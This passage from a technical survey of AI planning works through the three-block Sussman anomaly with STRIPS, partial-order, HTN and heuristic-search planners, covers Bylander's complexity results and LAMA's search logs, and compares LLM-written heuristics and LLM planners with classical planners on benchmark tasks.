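Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, used the violations to decide how to reorder subgoals. Tate calls the time for which an achieved condition has to stay true its *holding period*. INTERPLAN's trace on the three-block task begins like HACKER's. Clearing B breaks on(A, B), so INTERPLAN reverses the goals, and then clearing A breaks on(B, C). INTERPLAN then moves clear(A), the precondition that caused the second violation, to just before on(B, C). The list is now clear(A), on(B, C), on(A, B), and working through it in order gives the shortest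 plan. The run took about two seconds of computer time.

Tate defends this approach by arguing that most interleavings are never worth considering. Goals often don't interfere, so it is good to start by assuming that they don't, as long as the planner drops the assumption when it finds a contradiction.

Later versions of PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, made interleaving part of the basic search by replacing the stack with a set of pending goals. At each step, the planner can either apply an operator whose preconditions hold or choose an operator for any pending goal. On the three-block task, it might start with on(A, B), unstack C and put it down. It can then apply pick-up(A) immediately, or postpone it until B is on C.

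PRODIGY can now find the shortest plan, but it is not guaranteed to. If it picks up A straight away, it follows the same detour as STRIPS unless it backtracks. Users could write control rules for such choices, and PRODIGY could learn some from earlier problems. An advantage of this design is that PRODIGY always has a definite current state, so it can test any condition against that state or estimate its distance from the goal.

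### Leaving the order open

A *partial-order planner* orders two actions only when there is a reason to. It searches through unfinished plans, whereas STRIPS searches through states of the world. According to Hauskrecht's lecture slides, it can change an unfinished plan by adding an operator to satisfy an open condition, linking an action to a condition it satisfies, or putting two actions in order.

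The links prevent one subgoal from undoing another. A *causal link*

$$p \xrightarrow{\;c\;} q$$

records that action $p$ makes condition $c$ true and that action $q$ needs it. Another action $r$ is a *threat* to the link if it makes $c$ false and the ordering so far allows it to fall between $p$ and $q$. The planner can remove the threat by placing $r$ before $p$ or after $q$. If neither is possible, it has to backtrack and, for instance, find another way to supply $c$.

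The three-block task is easier to follow if each move is a single action, as in the encoding that Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, uses for the same problem. The goal conditions call for moving A onto B and moving B onto C. Moving A requires A to be clear, which calls for moving C to the table. All other preconditions already hold at the start, so the planner links them to the initial state. That makes ten links, and two of them face a threat:

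| Causal link | Threat | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The initial state supplies clear(B) for moving B onto C | Moving A onto B makes clear(B) false | Move A after B |
| The initial state supplies clear(C) for moving C to the table | Moving B onto C makes clear(C) false | Move B after C |

No action can come before the initial state, so each threat has only one resolution. Together, these resolutions fix the order of moves as C, then B, then A, which is the shortest plan. The planner never builds anything it has to take apart, and it doesn't matter which goal condition it works on first. With the hand operators, it would also have to protect handempty, which would keep each block's two actions together.

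A causal link is similar to Tate's holding period, but it also names the action that supplies the condition and the action that needs it. The finished plan therefore records what each action is for, which makes causal links useful for explaining plans.

The drawback is that an unfinished plan has no definite current state. While the order of A's move and B's move is still open, the planner can't tell whether C will be clear when it moves A. This makes it harder to estimate how much work remains. The planner also has to check every new action against the existing links, and in larger tasks many threats can be resolved in two ways, so it may have to search through combinations of them. As late as 1995, Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang complained in *Planning as refinement search* that, despite the long history of planning, researchers had done very little to compare the tradeoffs among such planners.

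### Having a person supply the breakdown

The planners described so far have to find a suitable order themselves, but a *hierarchical task network* (HTN) lets a person specify one in advance.

Nilsson and Fikes had already suggested giving STRIPS "fictitious" operators that didn't correspond to any robot routine. A plan could then contain a step such as "get the box out of the room", and the program would work out the details when the robot reached that step.

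Gnatyshak, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Goal-oriented Agent-based Simulation framework for High-Performance Computing*, describe a typical HTN and use it as the means-ends reasoner for simulated agents. A *compound task* comes with an ordered set of *methods*. Each method has conditions for its use and an ordered set of smaller tasks. These may be compound tasks or *primitive tasks*, which contain actions the agent can carry out. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain.

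For the three blocks, a person could write one method that builds a tower by putting the bottom block on the table, the middle block on it, and the top block on that. A second method, for putting one block on another, would clear both and then move the first. Given the goal tower, the planner expands "put C on the table" into unstacking C and putting it down, then moves B onto C and then A onto B. This gives the six-action plan without search.

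The HTN planner produces the same plan as the partial-order planner but records a different reason for the first action. The partial-order planner moves C because A has to be clear, whereas the HTN planner does so because its method puts the bottom block on the table first. Freeing A plays no part in the HTN planner's choice. Whoever wrote the method may have had that in mind, but the planner's trace doesn't record it.

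Methods contain the kind of "advice" that the designers of PDDL wanted to keep out of a domain description. They are useful when someone knows how to do the job and the planner has to be fast or follow an approved procedure. In situations nobody foresaw, however, a planner restricted to the given methods can miss a plan that the operators allow. Gnatyshak and colleagues ran up to 2,000 agents at once, but with only one compound task, one method and one primitive task, so their tests measured the speed of the simulation and not how well an HTN handles conflicting goals.

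### When one subgoal at a time is safe

*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) gives the condition for safely removing differences one at a time: there must be a set of subgoals that the planner can satisfy in some order without having to violate any it has already satisfied. Korf calls such subgoals *serializable*.

In the three-block task, on(A, B) can't safely come first, because B still has to move while A is on top of it. Achieving on(B, C) first is safe only if C is already on the table when B is placed on it. If C is still on A, B has to come off again. An order is therefore not safe merely because some plan achieves the subgoals in that order without undoing any, as the six-action plan does with on(B, C) and then on(A, B).

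The tutorial slides *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* give a stricter test, *trivial serializability*. Two subgoals pass it for a class of plans if every plan in the class for one subgoal can be extended to a plan for both. STRIPS can add actions only at the end of a plan, so its two-action plan for on(B, C) fails because any continuation has to take B off C. A partial-order planner can insert C's move before the same two actions, so the plan passes. The slides recommend the planner that commits to as much as possible while most of the problems at hand still pass, because plans with fewer commitments take more computation to handle.

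Another option is to change the subgoals. Korf points out that the interference between blocks comes from how people usually write the goal, and that requiring the bottom block to be on the table removes this interference. With ontable(C), on(B, C) and on(A, B), in that order, the stack planner from the start of this section finds the six-action plan at once. This works for any tower if the planner builds it from the bottom up. GPS would also have solved the problem with this list. But someone has to know which condition to add, and the main weakness of GPS was already that it needed a person to choose good differences.

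Gupta and Nau confirm that the task itself is easy. Their simple rule, which moves a block straight to its final position whenever that position is ready, solves the Sussman anomaly in the fewest possible moves. Some block problems are hard because they contain *deadlocks*, in which blocks stand in each other's way. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is A on D and B on C. The planner can achieve the two conditions in either order without undoing anything, but it must first put either A or B on the table. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to choose which blocks to put there. In one of their examples, moving a certain block to the table resolves three deadlocks, more than any other move, but every plan that includes this move takes at least 16 moves, and the shortest plan takes 15. So protecting finished subgoals is not enough to find a shortest plan.

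Reducing differences one at a time fails much more clearly on Rubik's Cube. The natural subgoals are to get each piece into its correct place and orientation, but all the published solutions Korf knew of disturb finished pieces to place others. He tested whether the number of correctly placed pieces indicates progress. For the 2 × 2 × 2 version, which has 3,674,160 states, he computed the true distance of every state from the solution. The average was 8.76 moves overall, and within about 10% of that for almost any number of correctly placed pieces. States that looked nearly finished were, if anything, farther away than average.

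Korf's remedy was to search for *macro-operators*, which are fixed sequences of moves. A macro can disturb finished pieces along the way, but by its end it has restored them all and placed one more. His program stores these sequences in a table with one column per subgoal, then solves the cube by applying one macro from each column. Because the planner compares states only at the ends of macros, it can achieve the subgoals one at a time without undoing earlier ones. The length of the solution is at most the length of the shortest one multiplied by the number of subgoals. A planner with such a table can look very much like GPS, but much of the search was done beforehand to fill the table.

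### How hard planning is in general

All of these remedies help with some tasks, but Bylander's results limit what any of them can guarantee. He proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan, given a finite list of facts and full knowledge of the initial state, is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that a computer can decide it using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the task, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. Researchers generally assume, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time and are harder than NP-complete ones.

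The memory bound comes from a recursive procedure. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ states, so a plan without repeated states has fewer than $2^n$ actions. To find out whether a plan of at most $N$ actions leads from one state to another, the procedure tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half in the same way, with a limit of $N/2$ actions. After about $n$ halvings, only single actions remain to check. The procedure stores only about $n$ states at a time, although it may run for a very long time.

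For the other half of the proof, Bylander showed that STRIPS operators can simulate a computer with limited memory. Some facts record which symbol is in each memory cell, others record what the machine is about to do, and three operators carry out each step of its program. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast, fully general planner could therefore quickly solve every problem that such machines can decide.

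No operator in this construction has more than two preconditions and two effects, so even operators simpler than those for the robot hand allow the hardest tasks. If operators can only make facts true, no plan needs more actions than there are facts, but deciding whether a plan exists is still NP-complete. Bylander did find a few classes of problems that a program can always solve in polynomial time, one of which includes a slightly modified version of the blocks world. Of these, only the class whose operators have no preconditions looks easy for means-ends analysis, and without preconditions there are no subgoals to pursue.

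Researchers still don't know where the hard cases begin. Bylander guessed that tasks with one effect per operator and a fixed number of preconditions would be easier than the general problem. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, report that later work disproved this for two preconditions, and that the case of one precondition and one effect, which is at least NP-hard, is still open. To find out whether it is harder than that, they looked for tasks whose shortest plans are as long as possible. The longest such plan has 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six, which took about two weeks of computation to confirm. With seven facts they found a plan of 50 actions but couldn't rule out a longer one. The number of states doubles with each extra fact while these lengths grow by about ten, which suggests that the plans may stay fairly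 short, although three small cases are weak evidence.

Bylander's results apply to linear, nonlinear and hierarchical planners, because they concern the tasks rather than the planning method. Unless PSPACE-complete problems are easy, a planner that accepts every STRIPS task will either take too long on some of them or fail to answer. A planner can avoid this by accepting only a restricted class of tasks, but Bylander expected that any restriction strong enough to guarantee speed would exclude knowledge that practical planners need.

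This is a worst-case result, and many of the tasks people give to planners are easier. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner measured difficulty by a quantity called width and gave a search procedure whose running time is exponential only in the width. In many standard test domains, tasks with a single-fact goal have small width, so the procedure solves them in low polynomial time. For goals with several conditions, they used the same search both to split the goal into subgoals and to solve the resulting problems.

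## Estimating how far a state is from the goal

Since the late 1990s, many of the most successful planners have gone back to searching forward from the initial state, one action at a time. They handle the huge number of states with a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how many actions remain before the goal. A heuristic serves much the same purpose as GPS's ranked differences and table of connections, but the program computes it from the operators, so nobody has to write it for each new task.

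### Rebuilding the subgoals after every action

The simplest form of means-ends analysis repeatedly adds an action that the agent can carry out now and that achieves part of the goal. *A Heuristic Estimator for Means-Ends Analysis in Planning* (McDermott, 1996) points out that there is often no such action. In the initial three-block state, for example, neither unstack(C, A) nor pick-up(B) achieves a goal condition. GPS and STRIPS turned unmet preconditions into subgoals and kept them as part of the search. McDermott's planner instead recomputed the whole hierarchy of subgoals after every action and used it to evaluate the new state.

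For the three blocks, the hierarchy contains the chain of three actions that GPS's method found for on(A, B), plus pick-up(B) and stack(B, C) for on(B, C). The total of five actions is a natural estimate of the distance to the goal. Once the hand has unstacked C, the planner discards this hierarchy and builds a new one.

The subgoals no longer commit the planner to anything, so it can stop working on one goal condition and turn to the other, which STRIPS could not do. But the estimate is crude because the graphs neglect interactions between goals, as McDermott (1999) says in *Using Regression-Match Graphs to Control Search in Planning*. These interactions are what make the three-block task awkward.

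### Ignoring what actions make false

The cheapest heuristic is *goal counting*. If $G$ is the set of goal conditions and $s$ a state, it counts the conditions that $s$ does not satisfy:

$$h_{GC}(s) = |G \setminus s|$$

This gives 2 for the initial state. It takes no account of how much work each condition needs.

The *delete relaxation* gives better estimates. It is a simplified version of the task in which actions never make anything false, so the transition function becomes

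$$\gamma^{+}(s,a) = s \cup \mathrm{add}(a) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s.$$

In the relaxed task, actions add facts but never remove them. After unstack(C, A), for example, the hand is holding C, C is still on A, and the hand is still empty. Any real plan also works in the relaxed task, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one.

Unfortunately, finding the length of the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, as Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, note. Their planner HSP therefore approximates it. It first estimates the cost $g_s(p)$ of making each fact $p$ true from state $s$:

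$$g_s(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \in s \\ \min_{a:\, p \in \mathrm{add}(a)} \left[ 1 + g_s(\mathrm{pre}(a)) \right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cost of a set of facts, such as an action's preconditions or the goal, can be either the sum or the maximum of the individual costs. The two choices give two heuristics:

$$h_{add}(s) = \sum_{p \in G} g_s(p) \qquad\qquad h_{max}(s) = \max_{p \in G} g_s(p)$$

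In the initial three-block state, both versions give the same costs for the individual facts:

| Fact | Cheapest action | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clear(A) | unstack(C, A) | 1 |
| holding(A) | pick-up(A) | 2 |
| on(A, B) | stack(A, B) | 3 |
| holding(B) | pick-up(B) | 1 |
| on(B, C) | stack(B, C) | 2 |

So h_add is 3 + 2 = 5 and h_max is 3. The true distance is 6.

h_max is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the true distance. It gives the number of rounds the relaxed task would need if any number of actions could happen at once, which is easy to compute. (*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) makes the same contrast between counting rounds and counting actions.) h_add is not admissible, because it counts shared work more than once. If two goals each need one action, and both actions need the same preparatory step, h_add gives 4 although three actions are enough.

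This last example comes from Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, which describes the planner that did best among the fully automatic systems at the 2000 planning competition. FF avoids the double counting by constructing an actual relaxed plan and counting its actions. It builds layers of facts, starting with the current state, and adds at each layer whatever the available actions can make true. When some layer contains the whole goal, FF works backwards and selects one action for each fact it needs. If $m$ is the number of that layer and $O_i$ the set of actions selected at step $i$, the estimate is

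$$h_{FF}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} |O_i|.$$

For the initial state, the relaxed plan is:

1. unstack C from A, and pick up B
2. pick up A, and stack B on C
3. stack A on B

The relaxed plan contains five actions and omits putting C down. In the relaxation, the hand stays empty whatever it picks up, so it never needs to let go of C. Constructing the plan takes only polynomial time because no fact becomes false, so no selected action can interfere with another. However, this method doesn't always find the shortest relaxed plan.

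### Two states with the same estimate

An estimate of 5 instead of 6 does little harm if the heuristic still ranks the next states correctly, because the agent uses that ranking to choose an action. The table compares the states after each of the two possible first actions, and then the states after two actions. The relaxed plans are the shortest ones.

| State | Unmet goals | h_max | h_add | Relaxed plan | True distance |
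| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial state | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C in the hand | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| B in the hand | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| C moved to the table | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B stacked on C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

After two actions, a planner that counts goals would choose the state with B on C, even though it is twice as far from the goal as the other state. The relaxed plan and h_add both estimate a distance of 4 for each state. From the state with B on C, the relaxed plan is to take B off C, take C off A, pick up A and stack it on B. In the relaxation, B is still on C after the hand has taken it off, so the plan doesn't include putting it back. The real distance is 8, because a real plan needs four more actions: putting B down, putting C down, picking B up again and stacking it on C.

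The relaxed plan does even worse after one action, because it ranks picking up B ahead of unstacking C. If the planner is holding B, stacking it on C achieves a goal condition and empties the hand, and in the relaxation C still counts as clear afterwards. If the planner is holding C, it has to use an action just to empty the hand.

h_max ranks both pairs correctly, though partly by luck. Its value is based only on the goal condition it estimates to be hardest, which here happens to be on(A, B), the one that B's early move makes harder. Bonet and Geffner found h_max often less informative than h_add because it ignores every other condition. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that h_add closely tracks the length of the shortest plan, which makes it good for comparing whole tasks, but a heuristic can do that and still fail to separate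 two neighbouring states.

### Going back to an earlier state

The usual protection against bad estimates is to remember the states that looked worse. *Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of the states it has generated but not yet expanded, and always expands the one with the lowest estimate. Expanding a state means generating the states that each applicable action leads to. With the shortest relaxed plan as the heuristic, a log of the search on the three-block task could look like this:

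| Order | State expanded | Estimate | True distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Initial state | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | B in the hand, C on A | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | B on C, C on A | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | C in the hand | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | All blocks on the table | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | B in the hand, A and C on the table | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | B on C, A and C on the table | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | A in the hand, B on C | 1 | 1 |

The search starts down the wrong path. In the third state, the only applicable action takes B off C again, which leads to a state the planner has already seen. It therefore returns to the state with C in the hand, and from there it finds the six-action plan. (At step 6, a state with A in the hand has the same estimate, so a planner that breaks ties differently might expand that one first.)

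According to the log, the first action in the plan, unstack(C, A), led to a state with a *higher* estimate than the alternative. The planner came back to it because the other branch had been exhausted. The final plan doesn't include this history, so most people reading it would guess that the planner chose the action because it brought the state closer to the goal.

The version of HSP that entered the 1998 planning competition didn't keep such a list. It moved to one of the best next states, broke ties at random, and restarted if the estimate failed to improve for too long. Bonet and Geffner report that it solved 82 of the 140 first-round problems, while its three competitors solved 63 or 64 each. In the smaller second round it solved 9 of 15, and the best planner solved 11. But this method can miss a plan even when one exists, so for HSP2 they switched to a best-first search that ranks each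 state by

$$f(s) = g(s) + W \cdot h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of actions taken so far and $W$ is 5. A large $W$ usually finds a plan faster but gives longer plans. With an admissible heuristic, the plan is at most $W$ times as long as the shortest one. HSP2 uses h_add, so it has no such guarantee.

### Cutting down the choices in FF

FF uses *enforced hill-climbing*, which commits to actions earlier. From the current state, it searches breadth-first until it finds a state with a strictly lower estimate, then permanently adds the actions leading there to the plan. With the values in the table, plain enforced hill-climbing would pick up B immediately, because doing so lowers the estimate from 5 to 4. It would later have to put B down again, and the finished plan would have at least eight actions.

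On tasks where the agent can always still reach the goal, this only adds extra actions to the plan. Other tasks contain *dead ends*, states from which no plan exists, and enforced hill-climbing can get stuck in one. FF then discards everything and starts again with a greedy best-first search.

During hill-climbing, FF also restricts itself to *helpful actions*. These are the applicable actions that achieve at least one fact the relaxed plan needs after its first step:

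$$H(s) = \{a : \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s,\ \mathrm{add}(a) \cap G_1(s) \neq \emptyset\}$$

Here $G_1(s)$ is the set of facts that the relaxed plan needs at layer 1. Hoffmann and Nebel compare helpful actions to McDermott's "favored actions", which he took from the part of his subgoal hierarchy that takes the least effort. If hundreds of blocks are on the table and the goal is only to put A on B, the only helpful action is pick-up(A). Restricting the search to helpful actions can also remove every plan. In one of their examples, a quick way of achieving the missing goal destroys another goal that a slower way preserves. The relaxed plan uses the quick way, so the first action of the slower way never counts as helpful.

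Restricting the search to helpful actions makes little difference on the three-block task. At the start, the relaxed plan needs clear(A) and holding(B) at layer 1, so both applicable actions are helpful. When all the blocks are on the table, the restriction excludes only picking up C.

FF can also detect the bad state by examining the actions in the relaxed plan, not just the plan's length. When an action has just achieved a goal condition, FF checks whether the relaxed plan from the new state contains an action that would make that condition false. If so, it discards the state. With B on C and C on A, the relaxed plan begins by unstacking B from C, which would undo the condition just achieved, so FF would discard this state.

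FF also has a *goal agenda*, which divides the goal conditions into groups before the search starts and adds one group at a time. If the agenda begins with on(B, C) alone in this example, the planner stacks B on C too soon, and the check doesn't stop it because the relaxed plan for that single condition is then empty. Hoffmann and Nebel present both techniques as heuristics that can miss solutions, and FF turns them off when it falls back on best-first search.

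### Landmarks and their order

A *landmark* is a fact that is true at some point in every plan for a task. The planner LAMA, which won the main competition for non-optimal planners in 2008, uses landmarks to estimate distance to the goal and to order subgoals. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, so *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a method that finds only some landmarks.

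The method works backwards from the goal conditions. If all the actions that could be the first to achieve a landmark share a precondition, that precondition is a landmark too. On the three-block task, on(A, B) requires holding(A), and holding(A) requires clear(A). Only unstack(C, A) can be the first action to make A clear, since the alternatives are circular, as in the GPS example. The method finds five landmarks that are false at the start: clear(A), holding(A), holding(B), on(A, B) and on(B, C).

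LAMA estimates the distance by counting the landmarks that the plan still has to achieve. If LAMA only crossed off each landmark the first time it became true, moving C to the table would leave four landmarks and stacking B on C would leave three, so the worse state would still look closer to the goal.

LAMA corrects this by adding a *reasonable ordering* between two landmarks when achieving the second one first would mean having to undo it. The hand can't free A until C is clear, and C is not clear while B is on it, so clear(A) should come before on(B, C). Likewise, the hand can't pick up B while A is on it, so on(B, C) should come before on(A, B). Tate's INTERPLAN found this order for the Sussman anomaly after running into two violations, but LAMA can compute it before the search begins.

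LAMA counts a landmark as achieved only after all the landmarks ordered before it have been achieved. When B is on C and A is still covered, on(B, C) doesn't count as achieved, and C has to become clear again. That leaves at least five landmarks to achieve, compared with four when C is on the table, so LAMA's landmark heuristic correctly ranks the state with C on the table as closer to the goal.

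Reasonable orderings are recommendations, since a plan can violate them and still reach the goal. When they contradict one another, LAMA drops some of them. In Richter and Westphal's experiments, landmarks helped moderately when all actions had the same cost and much more when costs varied.

### What a search log contains

For each state, a log of greedy best-first search needs only the state's parent, the action that led to it, its estimate, and the other states on the list at the time. An auditor can use these entries to verify that every expansion followed the rule. If the log also stores the relaxed plans, the auditor can see why an estimate, such as the 4 for the state with B on C, was wrong.

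LAMA's log would have to include much more information. LAMA runs the landmark heuristic alongside a version of FF's heuristic. For each heuristic, it keeps a regular list and a list of states reached by *preferred operators*, which correspond roughly to helpful actions. Each list has a priority that drops by 1 whenever the planner takes a state from it. When either heuristic reaches a new best value, the priorities of both preferred lists rise by 1,000. LAMA may therefore expand a particular state partly because its list had the highest priority.

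The recorded estimates can also mislead. To save time, LAMA puts a new state on its lists with its *parent's* estimate and computes the state's own estimate only when it takes the state off. When actions have different costs, LAMA adds the estimated cost to the estimated number of actions. It would therefore prefer two actions that cost 1 each (a total of 4) to five free actions (a total of 5). The same heuristic can also give different values in different planners. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes the planner LAMA extends, notes that its version of FF's heuristic may produce a relaxed plan of a different length than FF does.

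LAMA also keeps searching after it finds a plan, restarting from the initial state with a smaller weight $W$ to look for a lower-cost plan. An explanation of the final plan has to be based on the search that produced it, because an earlier search may have expanded the same states for different reasons.

A reader can still recover all of this from the log, because the program follows fixed rules. If it breaks ties randomly, as HSP does, the log must also include the random choices. But, as with breadth-first search, a reader can't tell from the order of expansion what an action is for, only that the planner expanded the state with C in the hand fourth, at an estimate of 5. A reader also can't tell whether a better plan lay beyond the states that the planner never expanded, since the log has only estimates for those.

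### Heuristics that programs learn or write

The heuristics described so far work for any domain. People have also written heuristics for particular domains, and programs can learn them from examples. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write domain-specific heuristics as Python functions.

Their prompt contained the PDDL domain, its smallest and largest training tasks, two worked examples of heuristics for other domains, some of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the same prompt 25 times for each domain and ran every resulting function on the training tasks, with five minutes per task. They kept the function that solved the most tasks, breaking ties by speed. Pyperplan, a simple planner written in Python, then ran greedy best-first search with the chosen function, without further use of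 the language model. A bad heuristic could therefore slow the search but couldn't produce an invalid plan.

They tested this on eight domains with 90 tasks each. The test tasks were much larger than the training ones; in the blocks world, for example, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. The first two rows below are for Pyperplan, and the others are for Fast Downward, a far more optimised planner written in C++.

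| Heuristic | Blocks world (of 90) | All domains (of 720) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | 66 | 373 |
| Relaxed plan, Pyperplan | 24 | 243 |
| Relaxed plan, Fast Downward | 27 | 295 |
| Goal counting | 32 | 294 |
| Landmark counting | 39 | 295 |
| h_add | 44 | 324 |
| Learned from training tasks | 72 | 371 |

The Pyperplan comparison is the cleanest because only the heuristic differs. In it, the language model's functions solved about 50% more tasks than the relaxed-plan heuristic. They also narrowly beat the learned heuristic, a function fitted statistically to training tasks from each domain. Writing all 200 functions with DeepSeek R1 cost about $6, and 8.5% of them crashed on every training task. A much smaller model had a crash rate of 64.5%, and its functions solved fewer tasks than the relaxed-plan heuristic.

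The advantage varied widely between domains. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the end, and each spanner works only once. R1's function solved 70 of the 90 tasks, while each of the general heuristics solved 30. The delete relaxation fails here because it treats a used spanner as still usable, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts. In Floortile, R1's function solved only 4 tasks, while h_add solved 14.

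Goal counting did surprisingly well, solving 294 tasks to the relaxed plan's 295. It did better in the blocks world, even though it chooses the wrong state in the three-block task. This is probably because it is so quick to compute that the search can make many more mistakes and still succeed. The comparison used plain greedy search, without the helpful actions that make relaxed plans more useful in FF.

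R1's function for the blocks world adds 1 for every misplaced block in the goal, plus 2 for each block on top of it. With C moved to the table, A and B are both misplaced and have nothing on them, so the estimate is 2. With B on C, only A is misplaced, but it has two blocks on top, so the estimate is 5. The function ranks the two states correctly, although both estimates are well below the true distances of 4 and 8.

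*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar approach to tasks with numerical quantities. The heuristic and the task description are both Rust programs, so that people can inspect, debug and test them. An auditor can use such code to recompute any estimate in the search log. Corrêa and colleagues also prompted the model to describe its heuristic in a comment, with a summary, its assumptions and a step-by-step account. The planner never runs that comment, so it may not match the calculation, and an auditor should trust the code where the two differ.

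## Using a language model as the planner

When a language model writes only a heuristic, a conventional search still chooses the actions. Researchers have also given language models more of the planning in three main ways. The model can write the whole plan, propose plans for a checker to accept or reject, or write PDDL files for a classical planner to solve.

### What each arrangement guarantees

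A language model that writes the whole plan is neither sound nor complete. It can include an action whose preconditions don't hold, and it can fail to find a plan when one exists.

Adding a checker makes the system sound. The language model proposes a plan, and a validator or similar program tests it. If the plan fails, the model receives the errors and tries again. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues named this arrangement *LLM-Modulo* in 2024. Every plan the system returns has passed the check, so a returned plan can only be wrong if the checker or the operators are wrong. The system is still not complete, because the model may never propose a plan that works. Each rejected plan also requires another call to the model.

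In the third arrangement, a classical planner chooses the actions. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement to LLM+P, a 2023 system in which a language model writes the problem file, a planner solves it, and a final step translates the plan into ordinary language. Any guarantees the planner normally provides still hold, but only for the task described in the files, which may differ from the task the person had in mind.

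A single wrong fact in the translation can produce a valid plan that is physically impossible. Suppose the language model translates the three-block task correctly but adds clear(A) to the initial state. The planner no longer has to move C. It can pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. These four actions satisfy both goal conditions, and a validator that reads the same files will accept them. In the final state, A is on B, B is on C, and C is still on A, which is impossible with real blocks. A planner that looks for the shortest plan would return this one instead of the correct six-action plan.

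| Arrangement | Guarantee | Main cost | Record for an auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model writes the plan | None | One long answer per task | The model's own text |
| Model proposes, checker decides | Every returned plan fits the operators | Another call after each rejection | The model's text and the checker's errors |
| Model writes PDDL, planner solves it | The planner's usual guarantees, for the task as written | Calls to write and correct the files | The planner's search log |

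With the third arrangement, an auditor can use the search log to find out why the planner chose an action, but not why the files contain clear(A), because the language model put it there.

### The case that language models can't plan

For several years, most of the evidence was against letting a language model plan alone. The best-known test was PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Its blocks-world tasks are small, with at most five blocks each, and can all be solved in 16 actions or fewer. Citing PlanBench, Debnath and colleagues report that leading models solved fewer than 3% of standard PDDL tasks.

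The most convincing evidence came from a "mystery" version of the blocks world, in which nonsense words replace names such as "stack" and "clear" but the preconditions and effects stay the same. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, but some early language models could not solve a single renamed task. A system that solves a task only when the words are familiar may be imitating the many solved block puzzles in its training text, and is probably not working out the plan from the operators.

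Researchers also tried *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps, and asking models to criticise their own plans. Neither helped much. A model that can't reliably recognise an invalid plan can't use its own criticism to remove one. For this reason, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that an external program check the plans, in their 2024 position paper *LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks*.

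This conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but it was riskier as a claim about language models in general, because it depended on later models failing the same test.

### A test on 360 new tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234 in a test much harder than PlanBench. Corrêa took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so the models couldn't have seen the solutions during training. The blocks-world tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 actions.

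Each language model had one attempt per task, without any tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA solved 204 tasks, and the winners of two tracks of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, solved 227 and 234.

Corrêa then repeated the test with random strings in place of every action, predicate and object name.

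| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks world | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
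| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

These results contradict the early conclusion that language models can't plan. The models also improved quickly between generations. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 with normal names and none with scrambled names, and GPT-5 solved 205 with normal names and 152 with scrambled names. Corrêa attributes GPT-5's improvement to its training on problems that require reasoning.

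Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from Childsnack, where an agent makes and serves sandwiches, and Spanner, where the delete relaxation is known to mislead planners. Plans in both domains are repetitive. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156. With only one attempt per task, chance also affects the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with normal ones, although scrambling is unlikely to have made them easier. Overall, the best model seems about as good as the best planner on this set, with different strengths.

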